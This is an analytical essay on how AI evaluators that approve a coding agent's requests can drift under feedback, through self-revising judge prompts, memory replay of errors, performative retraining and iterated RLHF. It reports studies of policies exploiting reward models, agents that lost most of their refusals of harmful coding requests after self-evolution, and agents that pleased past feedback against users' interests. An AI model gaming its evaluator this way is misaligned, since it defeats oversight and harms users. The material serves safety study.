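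### Prompts that change during use

A single piece of feedback can affect far more later verdicts when it becomes a written rule than when it is averaged with other feedback. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a judge that learns from experts' comments on its verdicts. A language model turns the comments into general guidelines, which go into every later prompt. The system also saves individual examples, especially ones the judge got wrong, and by default retrieves the five most relevant to each new case. In Databricks' tests, the judge visibly improved after two to ten examples. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used the method on judges of machine-learning notebooks. With about 50 labelled examples, it cut error by 74–89% on the three dimensions where the judges had disagreed most with experts.

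An evaluator that learns a lot from a few comments could also learn a lot from a bad one. One careless approval would barely change a running average of a thousand verdicts, but a model could turn it into a guideline such as "force-pushes to feature branches are routine". Databricks reports that its judge often agreed with experts on more than 90% of the examples it had already learned from, which would be a drawback if those examples were wrong. Databricks describes no tests with deliberately mistaken feedback, so we don't know how many later verdicts one bad comment would affect.

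MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* documents a function called "unalign", which removes what the judge learned from records that a developer considers wrong or outdated. For this to work, the system has to be able to trace each guideline to the records it came from.

A prompt that a model keeps rewriting can lose that connection. The method in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, called Learning While Evaluating, maintains a page of general advice for a judge that compares pairs of answers. For each pair, the judge:

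1. uses the advice to write instructions for that particular comparison;
2. follows them to choose the better answer;
3. writes feedback on its own decision.

After every four pairs, the judge revises the advice using its feedback. When the advice exceeds 10,000 characters, the system summarises it, and after that it would be hard to trace a line of advice back to the case that prompted it.

A selective version judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and learns only from pairs where the verdict changes with the order. The experiments used GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of answers about images. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy was 62.9% with a fixed prompt, 74.5% when the judge learned from every case, and 67.6% with selective learning. On Multimodal RewardBench, the figures were 80.8%, 79.9% and 83.6%, respectively. Learning from every case cost about 11 times as much as the fixed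 prompt and selective learning about four times as much, but only selective learning improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

The selective version doesn't learn from mistakes the judge makes consistently. With the fixed prompt, the judge chose the same wrong answer in both orders on 340 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, and the selective version skipped all of them. The order of the cases also affected accuracy when the judge learned from every case, with three random orderings of VL-RewardBench producing 71.3%, 74.6% and 77.6%. A running average would finish at the same value in any order, but a prompt that builds on its own earlier versions may not. This judge has no approvers, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of careless ones.

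Summarising can introduce new mistakes. To test repair methods, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) takes the case of a customer who returned defective headphones and wants a refund, and corrupts the summary to say that the customer wants to keep the headphones and receive a replacement. The company could get an equally wrong guideline when it summarises correct verdicts.

### Why deleting a bad rule may not be enough

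If the company deletes the guideline about force-pushes, the log still contains all the force-pushes it allowed, and a model that reads the log at the next update may infer the guideline again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They studied agents that improve by storing experience, and proposed keeping only the raw records and their outcomes. Their agent writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards.

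They tested this on three benchmarks with three language models, giving each agent ten rounds of memory updates. In all nine combinations, their agent beat one that stored its own rules, by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from their agent also learning which type of guidance works best for a task. A plainer agent that only retrieved raw records beat the rule-storing agent in seven of the nine. Wang and colleagues also report associations between earlier and later rules, which suggest that errors reproduce themselves but are weaker evidence than seeing a deleted error return.

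Even sound rules can have unwanted effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a benchmark of real software problems three times and summarise the strategies it had used. The agent's model refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the exercise, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from ordinary programming, so no approver had endorsed anything dangerous. The study tested an agent choosing its own actions rather than an evaluator judging another system, but the two decisions are similar enough that the company should test the evaluator on dangerous requests after every prompt revision, including revisions that concern only routine work.

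### Memories that replay errors

A memory of past cases keeps each mistake in one place, but an agent can still copy it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that query hospital records, plan a car's path and classify network attacks. Before each task, the agent retrieves between one and four similar past cases. Xiong and colleagues varied which finished runs went into the memory and measured the success rate:

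| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. This seems to happen because the agent tends to produce a similar output when a new task closely resembles a stored one, whether or not the stored output was right. If the new run is then stored, it can pass the error on. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues compared each memory with a version that retrieved the same cases but contained the correct paths. The performance gap grew over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's filter, and shrank under the strict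 filter.

They also tried deleting records from the memory that had led to poor results. This improved all three agents when the results were judged against known correct answers. When the language model judged them instead, the deletions harmed two agents, and the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The company has no answer key, so it would have to use approvals to decide which records to delete. Programmers who approve carelessly could then cause the system to delete careful verdicts that conflict with their approvals.

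Correcting a bad record is usually better than deleting it. *StateWise* (2026) changed a single memory record that an agent needed for its task, in 150 cases. On one measure of task success, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record, 45.3% with no record, and only modestly less than that with a wrong one. If the company changes the verdict on a mistakenly approved upload to "refuse", the evaluator gains an example of that danger, which it would not have if the record were deleted.

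The correction also has to survive later updates. In one example from *AMBER* (2026), a web-browsing agent that rewrote its notes lost the record that a command had failed, and it issued that command eight times in a single task. Another agent, which could only add to its notes, kept the record and never repeated the command. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each stored lesson to the run it came from, so an agent can compare the lesson with what happened, although the link doesn't guarantee that the lesson is right. The company could similarly keep a log that nobody overwrites, in which each correction points to the verdict it replaces and each guideline lists the verdicts it is based on.

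Even an accurate record of past approvals reflects the approvers' preferences. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and the feedback they had earned in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave an agent a new request with each history. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one example, a service agent offers refunds nobody has requested, because refunds had pleased earlier customers. The researchers designed the histories to encourage this behavior, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often it would occur in practice.

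All of these memory experiments used agents that carry out tasks. An evaluator that retrieves similar cases, as Databricks' judge does, would plausibly copy bad verdicts in the same way, but that is an inference.

### Updating the weights

Singh and colleagues directly studied evaluators with trained weights, measuring how well these judges cope with answers from newer models. They used two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, with about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They trained judges in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimization gives the judge a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same case and makes the correct one relatively more likely. The third method combines the two. A judge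 scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation.

Judges trained on older answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points on newer answers in mathematics but only 0.1 to 1.8 on MMLU-Pro, so how long a judge stays useful depends on the subject. Training on newer answers instead added 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. The newer judges also remained usable on older answers, where they scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the older judges in mathematics, and about the same or slightly higher on MMLU-Pro.

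A company would often rather continue training the evaluator it already has than train a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tested this on mathematics by giving three older judges, trained with direct preference optimization, one further pass through the newer answers. They write that this largely removed the advantage of training from scratch for two of the three, but their table of scores contradicts this. The extra training improved the judges' scores on newer answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, which left all three about four points behind judges trained from scratch on those answers.

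Continued training also made two of the judges worse on older answers, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. When a looser setting let the weights move further from their starting point, the same two judges ended up worse than before on both older and newer answers. Even correct labels may therefore fail to update an old judge. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the judges trained from scratch had three passes through the newer answers, and more training might have closed the gap.

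Research on other neural networks suggests that early training can also have lasting effects. Some reinforcement-learning agents overfit their first experiences and then learn too little from later ones (primacy bias). In image classification, a network that continues training from weights learned on earlier data (warm starting) can do worse on new examples than one trained from scratch on all the data. Networks trained on a long series of tasks can also gradually become less able to learn new ones (loss of plasticity). This evidence comes mainly from image classifiers and from agents in games and simulations. These effects might explain why the older judges improved so little, but Singh and colleagues didn't test for them.

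If the company trains its evaluator every weekend from the previous week's weights, it will have made 52 warm starts by the end of a year. It will also have no simple way to remove an approval from March, since every later version builds on the weights that approval helped to set. Occasionally retraining from the original model on the corrected log would deal with both problems but take more computation. But if each verdict in the pooled log counts equally, old approvals will lose influence as slowly as they do in a running average. Sampling recent verdicts more often would reduce that influence faster, but would also make the evaluator more sensitive to a week of careless verdicts.

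## When repeated retraining settles down, and where

Every weekend the company trains its evaluator on feedback that last week's evaluator helped to produce. Over a year, the evaluator's standard might settle, keep moving in one direction, or swing back and forth. It may also settle on a standard nobody would have chosen. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this kind of retraining. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the bank's prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

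### Data that depend on the model

Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define a model, such as the evaluator's weights, and let $z$ be one example, here a request and the feedback on it. In performative prediction, examples come from $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results when the company deploys model $\theta$, whereas ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues call $D$ the distribution map. For the company, it covers everything the evaluator's verdicts can change, including which requests the agent submits and how people respond to them.

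If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example, then the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It takes the data from the last deployment as given and looks for the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

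This procedure, repeated risk minimization, ignores the fact that the new model will change the data again. A model is performatively stable if the procedure returns the same model it started with. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

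In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Stability is much easier to check. The company can retrain once on the current evaluator's data and see whether anything changes. To establish optimality, it would have to know how well every other possible evaluator would do on the data that evaluator itself would produce.

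### A limit that follows its own feedback

Suppose the evaluator refuses any request to delete more than $\theta$ hundred files at once. The programmers' feedback each week shows what limit they would prefer. The evaluator then sets $\theta$ to the mean of their preferences, which minimizes the average squared distance from them.

If the programmers had no limit to get used to, they would prefer $\mu$ on average. But they do get used to the limit in force, which shifts their average preference to $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. This adds a constant to an example from Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Each update then gives

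$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

The limit stops changing at $\theta^* = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and every update multiplies the distance from that point by $\varepsilon$. With $\mu = 1$ and a starting limit of 100 files, the results are:

| $\varepsilon$ | First few limits, in hundreds of files | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
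| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 every week |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | Rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |

With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the evaluator ends up allowing the agent to delete 1,000 files at once, although the programmers would have preferred 100 without its influence. Every programmer answers honestly, and no single update raises the limit by more than 90 files. The limit takes 21 weeks to get within 10% of its final value, so a team that compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss the change.

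In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call feedback self-fulfilling if it reinforces a prediction and self-negating if it works against it. These correspond to positive and negative values of $\varepsilon$, respectively. Both occur in medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. If it predicts that a patient will return to hospital, they may provide follow-up care that prevents the return. The company could also get self-negating feedback, for instance if programmers demanded a looser limit whenever the evaluator became strict and a tighter one whenever it became lax.

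The same number determines how long a mistake lasts. Suppose one careless week raises the limit by 100 files. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, half the error is gone after one more update. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, halving the error takes almost seven updates, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it never shrinks. The model of Qiu and colleagues, in which people and an AI system recycle each other's confidence, has a similar threshold at 1.

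Nobody seems to have measured $\varepsilon$ for people who approve an AI agent's actions, but Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces allows a rough guess for a different task. If people respond in proportion to the network's bias, dividing their shift by that bias gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4 on average and nearly 0.8 in the last block. The network had also exaggerated the bias in its training labels, which taking a mean would not do. A loop that combines this exaggeration with people's response to the network could therefore be stronger than these values alone would imply.

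### When convergence is certain

Real evaluators have far more than one number to adjust. For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

1. The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that $W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ for any two models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. A small change to the evaluator may therefore cause only a small change in the data.
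2. The loss is $\beta$-jointly smooth. Its gradient, the slope that tells training which way to adjust the model, changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in either the model or the example.
3. The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the model's parameters. It curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$, so it has a single minimum with reasonably steep sides.

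If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. For squared loss on a single number, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the threshold is 1, as in the table.

The proof compares the results of deploying two different models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces from $\theta$'s data. The first condition implies that the two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ apart. The second implies that, at any given model, the gradients of the average loss on the two sets differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$.

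At $G(\theta')$ the gradient on the second set is zero, because $G(\theta')$ is the minimum there. (This assumes that the minimum isn't at the edge of the allowed range, a case the full proof also covers.) The gradient on the first set at the same place is therefore no larger than $\varepsilon\beta\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. But strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\gamma$ for every unit of distance from the minimum, so the first set's minimum, $G(\theta)$, must be close by:

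$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining is then a contraction, so by the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeating it leads to the same stable model from any starting model. If the ratio is 0.5, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance from the stable model by a factor of at least 1,024.

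Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples the loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the deployed model makes $y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so it has a minimum at one end of the range. Zero is a stable point, but from anywhere else retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Another example has squared loss but an abrupt response. If people want a setting of 1 whenever the current one is below a half, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable setting exists, although a setting of a half would have the lowest performative risk.

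Retraining can settle even outside the range where it is guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using 18,357 real loan records. In the simulation, applicants could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The researchers also tried a slower method that takes one small training step per round. This method also settled when responses were weak, even though none of the tested strengths met the condition for its guarantee.

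The basic theorem assumes the company sees the whole distribution of data each week. With a finite sample, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/2\beta$ and enough data, and the model ends up only close to the stable point. In the file example, independent sampling errors make the limit fluctuate around its stable value. The fluctuation is 1.2 times the weekly sampling error at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 2.3 times at $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

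Strong convexity is a bigger obstacle, because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) treat the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. They prove that retraining converges to a small neighbourhood of a stable model if the data change little enough when the predictions change.

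One of their examples closely resembles a coding agent facing an evaluator. When a social media site's classifier rejects a post, its author changes the parts that are easy to change and resubmits it. Mofakhami and colleagues model this by drawing new values for those parts after each rejection, and show that this process meets their conditions. However, their measure of change in the data works only if every model produces the same range of possible cases, in different proportions. The proof no longer applies if an agent discovers a kind of command that it would never have submitted under the old evaluator.

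All of these results also assume that the environment has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that such an environment responds to each model as if that model were the first deployed. But approvers remember, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, so programmers might keep adjusting for weeks after the evaluator has stopped changing.

### A stable standard can be a bad one

In the file example, the stable limit is also performatively optimal. If the programmers' preferences have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, the performative risk is

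$$PR(\theta) = \sigma^2 + \big(\mu - (1-\varepsilon)\theta\big)^2$$

The second term vanishes at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, a limit of 1,000 files matches the feedback it produces as closely as any limit could. A limit of 100 would match less closely, because programmers used to it would ask for 190. Both stability and optimality in this theory depend on the loss, and the company's loss measures agreement with the feedback $f$, so a limit can be stable and optimal without being close to the intended standard $y$.

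Optimality can even move the standard further away. Perdomo and colleagues give an example about predicting a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. It translates easily into approvals. Suppose programmers would approve 60% of one kind of request and 40% of another without help, but the evaluator shows them a predicted chance of approval, which sways them. The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta$ for the first kind and $\tfrac12 - \theta$ for the second, while the real rates are $\tfrac12 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, with $\mu = 0.1$. The stable and optimal values are

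$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the stable model predicts 63.3% for the first kind, and programmers then approve 63.3% of it. The optimal model predicts 70%, but programmers approve only 65%. Its squared error is still slightly lower, because the exaggerated prediction makes programmers' decisions more predictable. For an evaluator that is supposed to learn from people's judgement, this would be a reason not to aim for the performative optimum.

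Miller and colleagues show that retraining can also converge to the worst model available. They use the loss $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$ and a deployment that makes $z$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so it approaches the only stable point, 0. But the performative risk is

$$PR(\theta) = \left(\tfrac12 - 0.75\right)\theta^2 = -\tfrac14\theta^2$$

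which is highest at 0. Starting from $\theta = 1$, the loss after successive deployments is −0.25, −0.14 and −0.08, getting worse every time, even though each new model is the best possible fit to the data it was trained on. In this example retraining converges to the worst point whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, which is inside the range where the convergence theorem holds. Miller and colleagues invented the loss to make this point, so it doesn't suggest that real evaluators commonly end up in the worst place. It does rule out convergence as evidence of quality.

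Another of their examples shows lock-in. A model predicts an outcome from a feature $x$, and deploying it makes the average outcome equal its prediction, $\theta x$. Retraining therefore returns whatever $\theta$ the company started with. But the outcomes vary more when $\theta$ is large, so the models differ greatly in performative risk and only $\theta = 0$ is optimal. In the file example, this would correspond to $\mu = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, where programmers endorse whatever limit is in force. An early mistake would then be permanent, and it would pass every check for stability.

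Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the example, every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. When feedback effects are weak, retraining therefore does nearly as well as possible, as measured by that loss. Miller and colleagues note that the bound may be too loose to help. In their worst-case example, it is as wide as the whole range of allowed models.

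One proposal is to measure how the data respond to deployment instead of waiting for retraining to settle. A company first deploys a variety of models and estimates how the data depend on them. It then uses the estimate to calculate which model would do best. In a simulated bank, a few thousand samples were enough for this method, while a trial-and-error search that didn't model the response hadn't fully converged after a million.

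The company could give one group of programmers a limit of 50 files and another a limit of 200. If the groups then asked for 145 and 280 on average, a straight line through the two results would give $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1$. The company would learn that uninfluenced programmers want a limit of 100, which weekly retraining would never reveal, and could decide to keep the limit there. The calculation works only if the response is a straight line and both groups have had time to get used to their limits. The company would also have to use limits it believes are wrong, which would be hard to justify for dangerous actions unless the requests were harmless imitations.

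### Retraining more slowly or more cautiously

A company worried about feedback effects might update the evaluator only part of the way each week. If it moves the limit by a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the new average, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\mu + \varepsilon\theta_t - \theta_t)$$

The distance from the stable point is now multiplied by $1-\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ each week, but the stable point is still $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limit after a year is 466 files instead of 996, and it is still rising toward 1,000. Training on the whole history with equal weights would have a similar effect, bringing the limit to about 430 files after a year. As with the averages of past approvals, slower updates delay justified corrections as well as drift.

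Smaller steps fix overshooting. With $\varepsilon = -1.5$, full updates would make the limit swing further each week, while half-updates let it settle at 40 files. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, smaller steps slow the limit's growth but can't stop it, because the factor $1-\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ is above 1 for any positive step.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that small gradient steps converge, but under a stricter condition than the one for full retraining. As the steps shrink, the condition becomes $\varepsilon < \gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$, and this bound is one half for squared loss. They don't know whether the two methods really differ or the condition is just stricter than necessary. In the file example it is stricter than necessary, since small steps also converge for every $\varepsilon$ between one half and 1.

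Regularization, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference point $\theta_0$, changes where the process ends. If the penalty is $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, the file limit settles at

$$\theta^* = \frac{\mu + \lambda\theta_0}{1+\lambda-\varepsilon}$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ lies between $-(1+\lambda)$ and $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reference of 100 files, the limit at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ settles at 182 files instead of 1,000. Even at $\varepsilon = 1.1$, where it would otherwise have grown forever, it settles at 222. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and the range of models is bounded, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$.

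The reference point then matters a great deal. If the company mistakenly chose 500 files as the reference, the limit at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ would settle at 545. A good reference can also go out of date. Suppose the programmers aren't influenced at all, and a new kind of project makes 300 files the right limit. With the reference still at 100, the evaluator's limit would settle at 200.

Neither method corrects for careless feedback. If programmers would accept 500 files without thinking, even with no limit to influence them, then $\mu$ is 5 and the theory treats that as the truth.

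### Why a small change in scores can transform an agent

In the file example, only the programmers respond to the evaluator. An agent that the evaluator judges can respond much more sharply, especially if developers train it to get high scores. Developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of a language model's responses, then train the language model, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. In iterated RLHF, they repeat this cycle, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses each time.

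Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that iterated RLHF is an instance of performative prediction. The reward model is the deployed model, and its data are the responses of a policy trained to maximise its scores. A reward model would be performatively stable if people's comparisons of those responses gave no reason to change it. But a small change in a reward model can greatly change which policy is best, so the distribution map generally isn't $\varepsilon$-sensitive. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees steady convergence, though convergence remains possible.

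Xu (2025) explains this sensitivity mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*. A small change in rewards changes the value of each action only proportionally, but a policy that always picks the best action can still switch entirely to a different one. Suppose a coding agent can publish its work with either of two commands, and both score 0.80. If retraining raises the second command's score to 0.801, the best policy uses only that command. Xu proves that such jumps can occur after arbitrarily small changes whenever several actions tie for best. If the policy had been choosing evenly among $m$ tied actions, the jump moves $(m-1)/m$ of its probability, or at least half, to a single action.

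Ties and near-ties are probably common for language models, since there are usually many good ways to write a sentence or a program. A small revision of the company's evaluator could therefore cause a sudden, large increase in one type of request. If programmers have rarely seen such requests, next week's feedback will come from unfamiliar cases.

Developers can smooth the response by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied, a technique called entropy regularization. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the best policy then chooses it with probability

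$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the variety bonus. With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of 0.01 over one rival raises an action's probability from 50% to only 52.5%. With $\tau = 0.001$ it raises it to more than 99.99%.

Xu proves that a change in rewards can shift at most $1/(2\tau(1-d))$ times as much probability, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $d$ is the discount factor, the weight given to rewards one step later. A low temperature or a long planning horizon makes that multiple very large. The response then has no jumps but may still be too steep for retraining to converge. A high temperature, however, makes the agent choose lower-scoring actions more often.

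According to Xu, a penalty for moving away from the original model can also break ties by favouring whichever good option that model was already most likely to choose. Developers commonly train language models with such a penalty, so real policies may change less abruptly than the theory of perfect optimization predicts.

### Four rounds of retraining a reward model

Theory gives no guarantee here, so experiments are needed to see what happens in practice. Wolf and colleagues ran iterated RLHF for four rounds and measured over-optimization, which occurs when a policy earns high scores from the reward model without getting better by the true standard. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard, in place of human labellers. The reward models they trained had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

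In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps they tested the policy on 2,000 instructions that it hadn't seen. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds, and one version with four. The versions differed in three design choices:

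| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round; an equal-sized sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Scores used to train the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all reward models so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters, but the mean and minimum improved greatly at 160 million |
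| Starting point of the policy | Original model; last round's policy; a blend of last round's start and end | The original was most robust, the blend improved steadily, and last round's policy didn't recover |

The results are more encouraging than the theory. When Wolf and colleagues pooled the comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model each time, the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed from round to round. They measured the policy's distance from the original model by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the first round, the true score became negative once this distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever comparisons they used for training. New comparisons had added examples of the kinds of responses that earlier policies used to exploit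 the reward model.

Most versions improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in all of them. Part of the problem was also not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the true scores, the mismatch grew again in every round as the policy moved far from the original model. Four rounds are too few to show whether the process was approaching a stable point or would have started to drift later.

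Pooling may help mostly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set contained four times as many comparisons as the latest round alone. The equal-sized sample, which drew on every round but contained no more comparisons than the latest one, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Because training on pooled data takes more compute each round, the researchers tried combining old reward models instead. With the larger reward models, taking the mean or minimum of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round.

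The policy's starting point determined whether early damage could be undone. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had also made their responses less varied, which limited what later rounds could improve. Blending helped on average but couldn't repair the runs that had over-optimized most strongly. In these runs the lock-in was in the policy, since retraining the reward model on fresh and correct comparisons wasn't enough to correct the policy. Restarting from the original model avoids this but discards anything useful the policy had learned.

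This is a reason for the company to keep an early version of the coding agent and occasionally retrain from it, especially after discovering that the agent has been exploiting the evaluator. The advice to pool all feedback applies less well to the company. The simulated labeller applied the same standard in every round, without fatigue, so old labels were as good as new ones. In a log of real approvals, pooling would also preserve careless and outdated verdicts.

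The experiment also left out any influence on the approvers. The policy changed which responses the labeller saw, but nothing changed how the labeller judged them, so the kind of feedback that moved the file limit from 100 to 1,000 couldn't occur. The labeller also compared responses from the current policy regardless of how the reward model scored them, whereas the company's programmers normally see only the requests the evaluator has refused.

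## Keeping rejected cases visible so that early mistakes can be corrected

In the running example, the evaluator's verdict affects whether anyone can discover that it was wrong. If the evaluator allows an upload that exposes customer records, somebody will probably notice the damage and trace it back to the verdict. If it refuses a harmless upload, the upload never takes place, so no outcome shows that the refusal was a mistake.

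Researchers use the term selective labels for data that contain the correct answer only for cases an earlier decision let through. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail, where a judge can find out whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing them. A model trained on the known outcomes estimates how often released defendants reoffend, and that estimate may be a poor guide to how often detained defendants would have.

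Human verdicts in the example have a different gap, because they cover only the refusals that the agent can't work around. At the ratios in OpenAI's snapshot, 1,000 human verdicts a week would come out of about 2,300 refusals. The agent would work around the other 1,300 by itself, and those would produce neither an outcome nor a human verdict.

### Why bad first impressions last

Suppose the evaluator allows the first two requests of every new kind, and shuts the kind out if both turn out to be unacceptable. If requests of some kind are acceptable 80% of the time, the chance of two bad ones at the start is

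$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

Out of 100 such kinds, the evaluator will permanently refuse about four, because it gets no further outcomes that could change the score. Wrong approvals do get corrected, because the evaluator keeps seeing the outcomes of what it allows. A kind that is acceptable only 20% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through the first two requests, but the bad outcomes soon accumulate. After a year, most of the remaining mistakes will be wrong refusals.

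Waiting for five bad outcomes in a row at the start before shutting a kind out would cut the 4% to 0.03%, but the company would then suffer five bad actions instead of two from every kind that is never acceptable. A rule that shut a kind out after any two consecutive bad outcomes, however late, would eventually shut out every kind that ever goes wrong. A kind that is acceptable 80% of the time would last only 30 requests on average.

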